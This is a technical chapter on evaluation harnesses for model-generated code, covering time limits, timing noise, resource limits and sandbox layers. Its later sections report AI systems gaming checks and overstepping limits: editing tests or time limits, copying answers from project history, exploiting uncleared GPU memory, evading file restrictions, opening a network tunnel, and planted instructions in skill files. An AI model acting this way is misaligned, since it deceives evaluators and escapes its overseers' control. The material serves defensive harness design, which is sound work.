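A harness can measure a run in wall-clock time, which is the real time that passes, or in CPU time, which is the time processors spend on the program. A program that sleeps for ten seconds uses almost no CPU time, and one that keeps four processors busy for a second uses four seconds of it. If a harness runs more programs at once than the machine has processors, the programs take turns, so each needs more wall-clock time, but its CPU time changes much less.

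CPU time is therefore the fairer measure of an algorithm, although it still varies somewhat because programs on the same machine also compete for memory. But a CPU limit alone never stops a program that is deadlocked or waiting for input, since waiting uses no CPU time. A harness that judges programs by CPU time still needs a wall-clock limit, which can be several times as long.

A separate supervising process should enforce the limit. A simple supervisor works like this:

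```
start the program in a new process group
if it cannot start: record "infrastructure error" and stop
deadline = now + time limit
reason = none

while the program is running and reason is none:
    send it more of the test input, if any is left
    read whatever it has printed so far
    if the output is longer than the cap: reason = "too much output"
    if now is past the deadline: reason = "timed out"

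kill every process in the group
read the rest of the output, up to the cap

if reason is not none: record the reason
else if the exit status is not 0: record "crashed"
else: compare the output with the expected output
```

Several of these steps prevent faults that are easy to overlook.

**Child processes.** A program can start other programs, called child processes. If the supervisor kills only the process it started, the children keep running and slow down later tests. This often happens when a harness starts the program through a command shell, because the supervisor then kills the shell but not the program. A surviving child can also keep the output stream open, so a harness that waits for the stream to close will hang after the kill. Putting the program in its own process group lets the supervisor kill the children too, but a process can leave its group, so a sandbox needs a more reliable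 way to track child processes.

A correct program can exceed the time limit if the harness doesn't read its output during the run. Printed output travels to the harness through a buffer, which on Linux normally holds 64 kilobytes. A program that prints 100,000 six-digit numbers produces about 700 kilobytes. If the harness waits for the program to finish before reading anything, the buffer fills and the program pauses until there is room, so each waits for the other until the time limit expires. A large input can cause the same problem if the harness tries to send all of it before reading any output.

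Each run needs a cap on output as well as a time limit, because a loop that prints forever can produce gigabytes within seconds. A harness that stores all of it may run out of memory long before the time limit and crash, along with every other test it is running.

The exit status doesn't always show why a program stopped. On Linux, the supervisor normally ends a program with a kill signal, and the operating system sends the same signal when memory runs out, so both cases leave the same exit status. The supervisor therefore has to record that the deadline passed, as the code above does, instead of inferring it from the exit status afterwards.

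The supervisor must also allow for time that the program doesn't control. In the graph experiments above, a 90-second limit on the separate process capped the measured running times at only 60 to 75 seconds, partly because starting and managing the process took time. With a 2-second limit, even a fraction of a second of start-up time matters.

### Why a timer inside the program is weak

Some harnesses put the timer in the same process as the generated code. This is faster, because one process can test many programs in a row. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) prints such a harness in full. The harness sets an alarm before it calls each program. When the time is up, the operating system sends a signal, and a handler in the harness raises a Python exception to interrupt the program.

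But generated code can catch exceptions. Models often write code like this:

```
while True:
    try:
        step()
    except Exception:
        pass
```

If the alarm goes off during `step()`, the `except` clause catches the timer's exception, `pass` discards it, and the loop continues. The alarm goes off only once, so nothing else interrupts the program.

A single long operation can also delay the timeout. Python handles signals between its own instructions, and some built-in functions count as one instruction however long they take. The line `sum(range(10**12))` adds up a trillion numbers in one call, which takes hours. The signal arrives on time, but Python doesn't run the handler until the sum is complete. A program can also cancel the alarm, for instance by setting its own.

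Even when the timer works, it stops the code but does not clean up after it. Memory the program filled and threads it started can remain and affect the next program in the batch.

*A polynomial-time algorithm for recognizing high-bandwidth graphs* also advises that, for experiments in general, hard time limits are often unreliable without a separate process, especially for heavy calculations. An inner timer can still be useful if an outer one backs it up. During training, the sandbox server that Wang and colleagues use stops a request after 10 seconds. An outer limit like this ends a hung batch, but one program can leave the others in its batch without verdicts.

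### A correct program close to the limit

Suppose a correct program needs 1.9 seconds on average for a large test, and the limit is 2 seconds. The same program never takes exactly the same time twice. Assume that its running time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, or 0.095 seconds. The limit is then 0.1 seconds above the average, or about 1.05 standard deviations, and the chance of exceeding it is

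$$P(Z > 1.05) \approx 0.15$$

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. The program fails a single test about 15% of the time. If the problem has 20 tests of this size and the variation is independent, the program passes all of them with probability

$$(1-0.15)^{20} \approx 0.04$$

So a correct program that is on average faster than the limit fails 96 times out of 100. A slightly higher limit makes a large difference:

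| Limit | Chance of failing one test | Chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 15% | 4% |
| 2.1 s | 1.8% | 70% |
| 2.2 s | 0.08% | 98% |
| 2.5 s | Practically zero | Practically certain |

Random variation can also let a program pass when it is too slow. One that averages 2.1 seconds on a large test, with the same 5% variation, finishes within the 2-second limit about 17% of the time. That is its chance of a false pass if only one test is large. With 20 large tests, it has practically no chance of passing them all.

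In practice, running times don't vary fully independently from test to test. If another job slows the machine for a minute, it may slow all 20 tests. In the extreme case, where every test in a run is slow or fast by the same percentage, the program passes all 20 about 85% of the time. Its verdict still changes from run to run, as does the verdict on every other program near the limit.

### How much do measured times vary?

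*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of this variation for generated programs. The researchers wanted to reward a model for writing faster code, so they needed to know how reliable the timings were.

They describe a measured time with two kinds of error:

$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{\text{true}}\,(1+\varepsilon_{\text{prop}}) + \varepsilon_{\text{fixed}}$$

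Proportional timing error, such as that caused by a processor running slower than usual, grows with the length of the run. Fixed error, such as a delay in starting the program, is about the same for short and long runs. A fixed error of 50 milliseconds adds 2.5% to the measured time of a 2-second run but doubles that of a 50-millisecond run.

Most benchmark tests are short. The contest tests that Chambon and colleagues started from take 0.088 seconds on average, and in LiveCodeBench, an error of 53 milliseconds would be at least half of the measured time in 76% of runs. Chambon and colleagues simulated the effect of such errors by comparing two correct programs, one 20% slower than the other on average. With short tests and fixed errors of around 100 milliseconds, even the best time limit, chosen afterwards, identified the faster program only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.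 Counting the tests on which each program was faster worked better, because errors on individual tests partly cancel out.

They then compared two ways of running the programs. One was a service that ran each test in a sandbox on dedicated machines, with 1 gigabyte of memory and a hard limit of 10 seconds. The other was a local sandbox on the same kind of machines that were training the model. Repeated runs on the dedicated service varied by about 9%, so the 5% in the example above is not pessimistic.

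With a limit of 10 seconds, the two gave similar scores, because nearly all correct programs had enough time. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, the same programs got very different scores:

| Model that wrote the programs | Solved within 0.1 s, dedicated service | Solved within 0.1 s, local sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, standard training | 0.84% | 17.91% |
| 32B, trained for speed | 0.57% | 18.71% |
| 7B, standard training | 0.28% | 14.09% |
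| 7B, trained for speed | 0.56% | 11.20% |

For the first model, the local score is 21 times as high. The local sandbox reported shorter times, partly because its clock started only after the sandbox was running and the program had been compiled. The dedicated scores aren't necessarily right either, since a fixed delay of about 50 milliseconds would use up half of the limit before a program did any work. Neither column is a good measure of the models, and a different 7B model scores higher in each.

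Chambon and colleagues could not correct for the difference in speed between the two set-ups, which would have been easy if the difference were constant. They fitted four kinds of formula to 36,660 pairs of local and dedicated times, but on problems left out of the fit, every formula did worse than guessing the average. They also reran unchanged programs locally and ranked their speed against human solutions. A program's rank differed by 41 percentage points on average between its best and worst reruns.

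Local runs also failed outright when the machine was busy. Chambon and colleagues repeated 724 timing jobs while other software used part of the processors:

| Added load, as a share of processor capacity | Jobs that did not complete |
|---|---|
| None | 294 of 724 (41%) |
| 50% | 485 of 724 (67%) |
| 100% | 531 of 724 (73%) |
| 200% | 613 of 724 (85%) |

Some runs were extremely slow, and others ran out of memory. These jobs used tests designed to take longer than usual, so a harness for ordinary short tests should lose far fewer runs. But the cause is common, because training a model on its own test results means running programs while the model is generating new ones.

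### Timeouts and infrastructure errors

A dedicated service can fail too. Like faulty tests, infrastructure errors add up over a suite. If each test has an independent 0.1% chance of hitting an infrastructure error, a program with 100 tests has a 9.5% chance of hitting at least one. With a 2% chance per test and 30 tests, the chance is 45.5%. A harness that records these errors as timeouts would therefore fail many correct programs.

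Chambon and colleagues first retry an interrupted test on the service. If that doesn't work, they run it locally and use the result only to decide whether the program is correct. For tests that measure speed, they treat a local success as a timeout, which can lower the program's speed ranking but doesn't make it count as wrong.

Across 13 training runs, infrastructure errors and unreadable results averaged 0.05% for one model and 0.10% for the other, but they came in bursts that an average over a whole run would hide. During the worst burst, the share of programs that the service could judge without local help fell from about 98% to 54%, and the timeout rate rose to 14%, although the model and the tests had not changed. A sudden rise in timeouts across many unrelated problems is a warning sign of infrastructure trouble, because a change in the programs alone would rarely cause it.

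Wang and colleagues check their sandbox every 30 seconds and restart it if it stops responding. They retry a failed request up to five times, waiting 60 seconds between attempts. If it still fails, all the affected programs for that problem get a reward of zero. Their training method compares each program's reward with the average for its group, so identical rewards leave the model unchanged. But if only one program in the group got a zero this way, the model would learn to avoid a program that might be correct.

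### Resource limits for AI agents

Limits on memory and processors can change a verdict too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark of command-line tasks from the previous section. Each task comes with recommended memory and processor capacity. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors.

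They traced the difference to how each system enforced the same recommendations. A container, the isolated environment in which a task runs, has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief memory spike could kill the container. The system behind the official leaderboard let containers temporarily exceed that amount.

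The engineers then ran the benchmark with six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, using the same Claude model and the same tasks:

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the recommended resources | 2.1% | No significant difference |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

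When agents got three times the resources allowed under strict enforcement, errors fell by almost two thirds, but the score hardly changed because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap reduced errors by only 1.6 more points but raised the score by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. With more memory, agents could use methods that were impossible before, such as installing large software packages. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a standard set of Python packages, which exhausts the memory under tight limits. Other models write the calculation themselves and need much less memory.

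The 6-point difference is between the most extreme settings, and the spread across moderate settings was just under 2 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the set-ups match. The engineers saw an effect in the same direction with other Claude models but did not rigorously test models from other companies.

The Terminal-Bench developers used this method for version 4.0, released in August 2026. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an 8-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. One smaller model, Sonnet 5, still timed out occasionally. It used 21.6 billion tokens (pieces of text) for the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The remaining errors are mostly refusals or replies that exceed the maximum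 length.

These results apply only partly to single programs. An agent chooses its next step during the run, so more memory or time can let it try a different approach, but a generated program is fixed before the run begins, so more resources can only let it finish. An agent's time also includes the model's reply time, which depends on how busy the model's servers are. The 6 points therefore don't show how memory limits affect contest problems, and the 8 hours don't show how long a sorting program should run. The effect varies even among agent benchmarks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

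Enforcement also matters for memory limits. Two harnesses can both have a nominal limit of 1 gigabyte, but one may kill a correct program that briefly exceeds it while the other lets the program continue.

### How to calibrate a limit

Calibrating a time limit starts with several solutions known to be correct, written in the language the model will use. They run on the largest tests, with far more time than they should need. The machines and the number of programs running at once are the same as in the real evaluation. Each solution needs several runs to show how much its running time varies.

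Variation in run time sets a minimum for the limit. With the 9% variation that Chambon and colleagues measured and 20 equally large tests, a program passes all 20 about 99% of the time if the limit is 30% above its average time. The limit also needs a fixed allowance for starting the program, which matters most on short tests. This minimum applies to the slowest correct solution that should pass. A model may write a correct program slower than any of the human ones, so doubling or tripling the slowest time is safer if the tests permit it.

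The next step is to run solutions known to be too slow. If they take ten times as long as the limit, it can be raised considerably and still reject them. If they take only slightly longer than the correct solutions, no limit will separate the two groups reliably. Larger tests solve this better than a tighter limit, because the gap between a fast and a slow algorithm usually widens as the input grows.

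Stored running times make it easy to test how much the choice matters. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which evaluates agents on reasoning tasks, rescored the same attempts under 17 lower time caps, counting a correct attempt as a failure if it finished too late. No model had to run again. This only works for limits shorter than the original, since nobody knows when a stopped run would have finished. Chambon and colleagues did the same for programs that a 7B model wrote for LiveCodeBench:

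| Limit per test | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| 10 s | 44.2% |
| 5 s | 43.6% |
| 2 s | 42.0% |
| 1 s | 40.1% |
| 0.5 s | 37.2% |
| 0.1 s | 30.6% |

Halving the limit from 10 to 5 seconds lowers this model's score by only 0.6 points, which means that few of its programs take between 5 and 10 seconds. Below 1 second, the score falls faster and depends more on the machine. For a benchmark meant to measure correctness, a limit in the range where the score barely changes is better.

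A harness can also rerun the tests that timed out, ideally when the machine is less busy. Interruptions can only lengthen a run, so the shortest of several times is usually closest to the time the program itself needs. In the example with the 2-second limit, allowing up to three attempts per test raises the correct program's chance of passing all 20 tests from 4% to about 94%. But it also raises the 2.1-second program's chance of passing a single test from 17% to 43%. Reruns are therefore safest when fast and slow algorithms have very different running times on the tests.

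Finally, a time limit is valid only for the machines it was calibrated on. Chambon and colleagues compared stored run times with new ones from the same service after its machines had changed. On average, the new time was 0.63 times the old one plus 53 milliseconds. At that rate, a program that once took 3.1 seconds would now take 2, so an unchanged 2-second limit would accept programs that it used to reject. When the resources available to agents change, Terminal-Bench raises the first number of its version, and every model has to be tested again.

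## What can generated code do to the machine and to its own verdict?

A harness should treat generated code as untrusted, even if nobody involved means any harm, because usually no one has read it before it runs. To score a model on HumanEval, Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs for each of the 164 problems, or 32,800 in all. Reading them at one minute each would take one person 68 eight-hour days.

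Large batches also make rare mistakes likely. If one program in 10,000 does something destructive, the chance that a batch of 32,800 contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.9999^{32{,}800} \approx 0.96$$

A program normally has the same permissions as the harness that starts it. If the harness can delete the test files, contact other machines or read the password to a cloud account, every program it runs can too, unless something prevents it.

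Chen and colleagues warned in 2021 that running generated code is a security risk, because generated programs are often incorrect and public programs have unknown intent. Their model, Codex, had learned from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, which is known to host some malicious programs. Their sandbox had to stop a program from changing the host computer or its network, gaining lasting access to either, reading sensitive resources or sending data out. They used gVisor, which imitates the host's resources instead of sharing them with the program, and a firewall that blocked every connection except those needed to control the experiment. *SandboxEval* (2025) adds that somebody could manipulate a model into attacking the system it runs on.

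*The Missing Half* (2026), a paper on safety risks during training, reports that several open-source projects train models by running model-written code without a sandbox.

### Accidental damage

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system in which a language model runs its own machine-learning experiments, at first with very little isolation. In one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and Python processes multiplied until a person stepped in. If every copy starts one more copy each second, there are about 1,000 processes after 10 seconds and over a million after 20. A time limit alone may act too late, so the harness also needs a cap on the number of processes.

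In another run, the system changed its code to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model in training) after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. A limit gives little protection if the program can change it. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Ordinary commands can also crash a machine. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the platform on which the company DeepSeek runs its agents' code. One agent searched every file on the system for a piece of text. When the search read a special file containing information about memory, it triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a security exercise, another agent ran attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to the target machine, and crashed its own kernel.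 A third agent used a command that prints the same text forever, and the platform recorded all of the output, tens of gigabytes of it.

Programs can overwrite data in memory as well as on disk. *Racer* (2026) examines 82 bugs in 23 libraries for graphics processors. One kernel writes 4,096 results even when the output has room for only 64. The first 64 match the reference, so a test that checks only those passes, but the other 4,032 overwrite whatever lies beyond the output in memory.

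The evidence on deleted files comes from staged tests. *SABER* (2026) places agents in project folders inside a sandbox, where their commands have lasting effects. It covers hazards such as overly broad deletion commands and resetting a whole database when a small change would do. A contest program rarely needs to delete anything, but one that cleans up its temporary files could remove the harness's files too if both use the same folder.

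Another foreseen risk is that generated code exposes credentials. Suppose the harness keeps the key to a cloud account in an environment variable, a setting that programs inherit from whatever starts them. A generated program that prints all its environment variables for debugging would copy the key into the harness's log, and anyone who later published the log would expose the key.

Unwanted network activity has happened in practice. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident at Alibaba during the training of ROME, an agent model. The company's cloud firewall flagged the training servers for probing internal networks and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or a break-in, but the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the actions that caused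 it. In one case, the agent had opened a tunnel to an outside computer that could allow remote access. None of this was requested in the prompts or required by the tasks. The account comes only from the developers and doesn't establish why the model acted this way, but the matching logs make an outside attacker unlikely.

Finally, a program can leave something behind that changes the next test. Suppose a program for the distinct-values task appends its input to a file, then reads the file and counts the distinct values. For `3 3 7 9 9`, it correctly prints `3`. If the next test is `1 2` and the file is still there, the program counts five values instead of two. This is a false failure, because the program would pass every test in a clean folder. Leftovers can also cause a false pass if a wrong program reads a correct result from an earlier run.

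### Poisoned packages and hidden instructions

Generated code can also install harmful code written by an attacker. Programs often use packages, which are collections of ready-made code that anyone can publish. An attacker can publish a harmful package under a slight misspelling of a popular name, so that a program installs it by mistake. The AI Scientist sometimes imported unfamiliar libraries, which its developers considered a safety concern, although they don't describe any resulting harm. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) presents a research system that, as a precaution, checks each requested package for a look-alike name and examines its publisher, popularity and release history.

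Hidden instructions mainly threaten agents, because agents read files while they work. A comment in a source file might contain an instruction to run a command, and the agent might treat it as part of the task. *SABER* tests for this by placing instructions in source files, build settings and tool output.

*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with commands planted in skill files, which give an agent instructions for a particular kind of work. Agents said they would run the planted commands, but the researchers could verify almost no executions. They attribute this to their 120-second time limit and restrictive sandbox rather than to the agents' caution. The experiment therefore shows that planted text can influence an agent's plans, but it gives little evidence of how often damage would follow.

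### How can a program affect its own verdict?

Some commands can harm both the machine and the verdict. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks. The agent worked in a container without network access and earned a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed. The logs showed attempts to use `chattr`, a Linux command that can lock a file against changes or unlock it. Verma describes the attempts as locking files, although the option quoted normally unlocks them. Locking a file could stop the environment from working, and unlocking one could leave a protected test open to changes. Verma concludes that the harness should filter the agent's commands as well as cut off the network. The paper doesn't report how common such attempts were.

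A program that interferes with the check can pass without solving the task. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model raises its score this way. The program can read answers left within its reach, alter the tests, report its own results, or contain code fitted to known tests.

Answers can remain in a project's history, a settings file or a log. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model IQuest-Coder-V1 copied the developers' fixes from the project history for about a quarter of the correct answers behind its reported SWE-bench score of 81.4%. On DeepSeek's platform, agents searched internal logs for leftover answers. After DeepSeek restricted access to these files, one agent tried to get around the restriction, which damaged the file system's records and forced the file system to shut down.

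An agent that can edit the tests can change what counts as correct. The blog post *Your coding agent can cheat on its tests* examines eight runs by one agent on SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark built from recent software faults. Four runs passed, and in three of those the agent had edited its own test files. In at least one case, the fix was correct. The benchmark restores the original tests before judging, so these edits could not affect the verdict. Editing a test isn't always cheating, since developers often update tests when they change a program. The sample is very small, and the post promotes its author's own tool for reviewing runs.

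A program can change its own verdict if it can write to the place where the harness reads that verdict. The risk is greater if the program and the tests share a process. Many harnesses that use assertions treat an exit status of 0 as a pass. If the program exits normally before the assertions run, the status is 0 even though nothing was tested. The harness should require evidence that every test ran.

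A model can also fit its program to tests it has seen. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reviewed six suspicious kernels by hand. Two were legitimate, because they relied only on array sizes that the task specified. The other four exploited features such as statistical coincidences in the test data. When the researchers removed the test inputs from the prompt and generated the kernels again, none of the models repeated these exploits. The researchers did this only for the four affected problems, because someone has to describe the expected arrays for each one.

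### KernelBench's uncleared memory

KernelBench also accepted kernels that did no work at all. In *KernelBench v0.1*, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab explains that the harness read the kernel's output from the same area of memory that the reference implementation had used. In simplified form, a test that adds the lists `1 2` and `3 4` could go like this:

1. The reference implementation calculates `4 6` and writes the result to a block of memory on the graphics processor.
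2. The harness keeps a copy for the comparison and releases the block, but does not clear it.
3. The generated kernel requests memory for its output and receives the same block.
4. The kernel does nothing, so the block still contains `4 6`.
5. The harness compares the block with its copy, finds no difference and records a pass.

More random inputs wouldn't help, because the reference implementation would leave behind the right answer for each new input. This fault is therefore separate from KernelBench's weak random inputs, which better-chosen tests can fix. Zhu and colleagues describe a related problem in which a kernel can find the correct result by reading memory outside its own array.

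Such a fault can distort measurements of speed as well as correctness, since a kernel that skips the calculation is very fast. The Japanese company Sakana AI claimed that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could make code 10 to 100 times faster. It later admitted that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the harness, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. According to Hackster.io's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana apologized, strengthened its harness and began revising its results.

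*Kevin* (2025) reports reward hacking during reinforcement learning on 180 KernelBench tasks, including kernels that copied the reference implementation. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) note that the model also learned to reuse the reference run's output. The developers added rule-based checks and larger problems, and ran the generated kernel before the reference implementation. In that order, the reference output doesn't exist yet when the kernel runs. But if the harness repeats a test with the same input, the reference output from the previous round may still be in memory.

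Clearing the memory before each run is safer, but filling it with zeros can hide a different bug. Some kernels add their results to whatever the output already contains, which gives the right answer only if the memory starts at zero. *Racer* reports a case where a warning about uninitialized memory disappeared once the memory was set to zero. A harness can expose both faults by filling the output with an unusual value that would be wrong for the test.

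### The BenchJack audit

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to find out how many benchmarks are open to interference. It uses a coding agent to map how a benchmark judges solutions, search for eight classes of flaw, and then try to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The agent must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

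BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. On nine of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it achieved a near-perfect score without solving a single task. The two most common causes were poor separation between the agent and the evaluation, and trust in results that the agent could influence. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is, because one flaw that affects every task can matter more than dozens that each affect a single task.

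Repairs often blocked only the attacks that had already been found. After one round of patches, the original attacks almost always failed, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to basic design choices, such as running the agent and the evaluation in the same environment, which a small patch can't undo.

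The researchers continued with the four more secure benchmarks. Within three rounds, the share of vulnerable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero for WebArena and OSWorld. A zero means that BenchJack found no further attack, but another method might. The audit measures what is possible, so a near-perfect result doesn't mean models earned their published scores by attacking the benchmark.

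### NIST's review of agent transcripts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched records of its own past evaluations for cheating and published the results in 2025. A tool based on language models flagged suspicious runs, and people checked every successful case. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results, count a run as cheating if the model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, even if the model breaks no explicit rule.

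| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of runs that succeeded this way |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or fitted code to the tests | At least 0.2% |
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | At least 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Overwhelmed the server instead of exploiting the intended weakness | At least 4.8% |

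Cybench and CVE-Bench test hacking skills, so the figures for SWE-bench Verified are the most relevant to generated code. They are averages over five models that differed widely. All five cases of disabled checks or fitted code came from o4-mini, making up 1% of its 498 runs, and both successful lookups came from o3. The shares are minimums because the review may have missed cases.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All five models edited test code on SWE-bench Verified at least once, but the edits never helped because the harness restored the tests before grading the code. The low shares therefore partly reflect the harness's protections.

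Other evaluations have found far higher rates. Wang and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR found reward hacking in over 30% of evaluation runs of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. NIST also describes a study that measured cheating with "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These tests give models an unusually strong incentive to cheat, so their rates don't apply to ordinary tasks, but the increase with capability suggests that the low figures from 2025 may not hold for newer models.

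### Design rules for the harness

The program should have no access to the expected outputs or the comparison. For the distinct-values task, the harness can send only the input `3 3 7 9 9` into the sandbox, collect the printed output and compare it with the expected `3` in a separate process outside. The program can still print anything, but it can't change how its output is checked.

To test a function, a small script inside the sandbox can call it and print the returned value for comparison outside, which avoids putting the expected answer in an assertion next to the generated code. Converting the value to text can lose information. For example, JSON turns a Python tuple into a list, so a comparison that distinguishes the two could fail a correct program. The harness must also read the output only as data. Wang and colleagues' checklist forbids running agent-controlled text as code.

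Some tasks require an agent to change a project that contains its own tests. The harness should then restore the original tests before judging, as SWE-bench does. But SWE-bench doesn't reset every other file that can influence a test run, and BenchJack exploited this. A safer method is to copy only the permitted source files into a fresh copy of the project. The instructions have to specify the permitted files, or a correct solution may fail because the harness left out a file it needs. Restoring the tests also hides any attempt to change them, so the harness should save the agent's edits for review.

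Each run should start clean, with a new working folder, no surviving processes and no old results in memory. DeepSeek uses separate accounts for the agents that build environments and those that later solve tasks in them, and removes leftover data in between. If a clean start added a tenth of a second to each of the 300 million runs in the CodeContests+ study, the total would be almost a year of computing time, or about eight hours spread over 1,000 machines. Starting clean once per program instead of once per test takes less time, but then one test can affect the next.

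CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends removing leaked solutions and adding hidden tests that use different values from the visible ones. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline so agents can't look up later versions of the code.

Before using a harness, its developers should run an empty program on every task. If the program passes, either the check is faulty or the correct output is empty, and a person can tell which. This test would have exposed KernelBench's uncleared memory, provided the empty kernel ran after the reference implementation, as in a real evaluation. It also catches tasks like those in τ-bench that reward an agent for doing nothing. It can't reveal flaws that appear only when a program actively interferes with the harness. It also can't reveal a harness that rejects everything, so the developers should confirm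 that a known correct solution to each task passes.

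## How is generated code isolated, and what does isolation leave open?

No single mechanism prevents all the damage a generated program might do, so a sandbox combines several. Most harnesses run on Linux, where nearly all of these mechanisms act between the program and the kernel. A program can do arithmetic on its own, but to open a file, start another process or contact another machine, it has to send the kernel a request, called a **system call**, which the kernel can refuse.

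### Building a sandbox layer by layer

**A separate process** has its own memory, so the generated program can't change the harness's variables, and the harness keeps running if the program crashes. But the program still has the harness's permissions, so it can delete the harness's files or stop the harness.

**An unprivileged user** is an account that owns none of the harness's files. If the program runs under such an account, the kernel rejects attempts to change those files or stop the harness's processes. The program can still read anything all users can read, fill the disk wherever it may write, and use the network. Some installed tools, such as `sudo`, run with an administrator's rights no matter who starts them. The Linux setting `no_new_privs` prevents a program from gaining rights through them.

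**Limits on memory, processes and output** keep one program from using up resources that others need, as time limits do for processor time. Many of the older Linux limits apply to each process separately, so with a memory limit of 1 gigabyte, a program and ten child processes can together use 11 gigabytes. Control groups, a newer kernel feature, set one limit for a program and all its children. None of these limits protects files that the program has permission to change.

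**A temporary file system** gives the program read-only access to the system's files and one empty folder it can write to. The harness deletes the folder after the run, so nothing the program wrote there can affect the next test. The program can still read the system's files, so the harness has to keep passwords and expected outputs where the program can't see them.

Linux can cut a program off from the network by running it in a new network namespace, a separate set of network connections with no link to the outside. The program then can't send data out or download packages, but it can still leave data in a shared folder for another program with network access.

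**A filter on system calls** rejects requests that the program shouldn't need. Linux has several hundred system calls, but a program that counts distinct values uses only a few dozen. Each call runs kernel code that may contain a bug, so allowing fewer calls exposes fewer bugs. The kernel's filter, seccomp, checks each call's number but can't read a file name passed with it, so it can block the opening of all files but can't allow one file and block another. It also can't prevent misuse of a call that every program needs, such as the one that writes output.

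### Why blocking function names is not isolation

Some harnesses try to remove dangerous functions from Python. The HumanEval harness replaces `os.system`, `os.kill` and many other functions with `None` before it runs a program, and a comment in its code warns that this is not a security sandbox. The harness makes these replacements inside the process that runs the generated program, and that process keeps all its permissions. The program can still make the same system calls through other Python modules or C libraries, and the kernel will carry them out.

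Replacing functions prevents some accidents but can also cause false failures. If a harness replaces `exit` with `None`, a correct program that prints its answer and then calls `exit()` crashes on its last line.

Scanning the code for dangerous commands has similar problems. A search for `rm -rf`, the shell command that deletes a folder and everything in it, misses Python's `shutil.rmtree`, which does the same thing. A scan can also reject harmless code because a forbidden word appears in a comment or as a variable name, such as `system` in a program that solves systems of equations.

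In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) present a Linux sandbox that can pass each command to a function supplied by the user. They warn that matching a command's name can't contain hostile code, because a program can rename the tool or include its own version. Kernel rules contain the code, and the name is used only as a signal. For example, when installation ends and the untrusted program starts, the function can cut off the network for the rest of the run.

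### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A container combines several of these layers. The program has its own files, processes and network, and its files come from an image, a prepared package with the necessary languages and libraries. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes a Docker container as the typical sandbox for model-written code, one that isolates the program from the host. In that paper's setup, the model has network access inside the container.

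Container isolation depends on the kernel, which all containers on a machine share with the host. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects all of them. A DeepSeek agent once crashed a kernel just by searching every file for a piece of text, and on a machine running many containers, a crash like that ends every run.

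gVisor puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program that receives the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, so the generated program rarely reaches the host's kernel directly. But gVisor has to imitate Linux closely enough for every program to work. Wang and Zheng note that it can cause compatibility and speed problems for build tools that depend on fine details of system calls.

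A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Firecracker, the best-known system for running microVMs, uses the processor's virtualization features and emulates only a few devices, which leaves less code to attack. If generated code crashes its microVM's kernel, only that microVM stops.

The start-up times in the table come from Wang and Zheng. The figures for gVisor's runtime overhead come from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare agents.

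| Method | Protection | Start-up time | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Kernel rules for one process; shares the host's kernel | About 6 ms | Needs a recent version of Linux |
| Firejail or Bubblewrap | Separate view of files and network; shares the host's kernel | About 30 ms | Limited control over system calls |
| Docker container | Separate files, processes and network; shares the host's kernel | About 300 ms | Building and storing images |
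| gVisor | Second kernel between the program and the host | About 200 ms | 2–5 ms more per network connection; about 20–40% overhead on sequential file reads |
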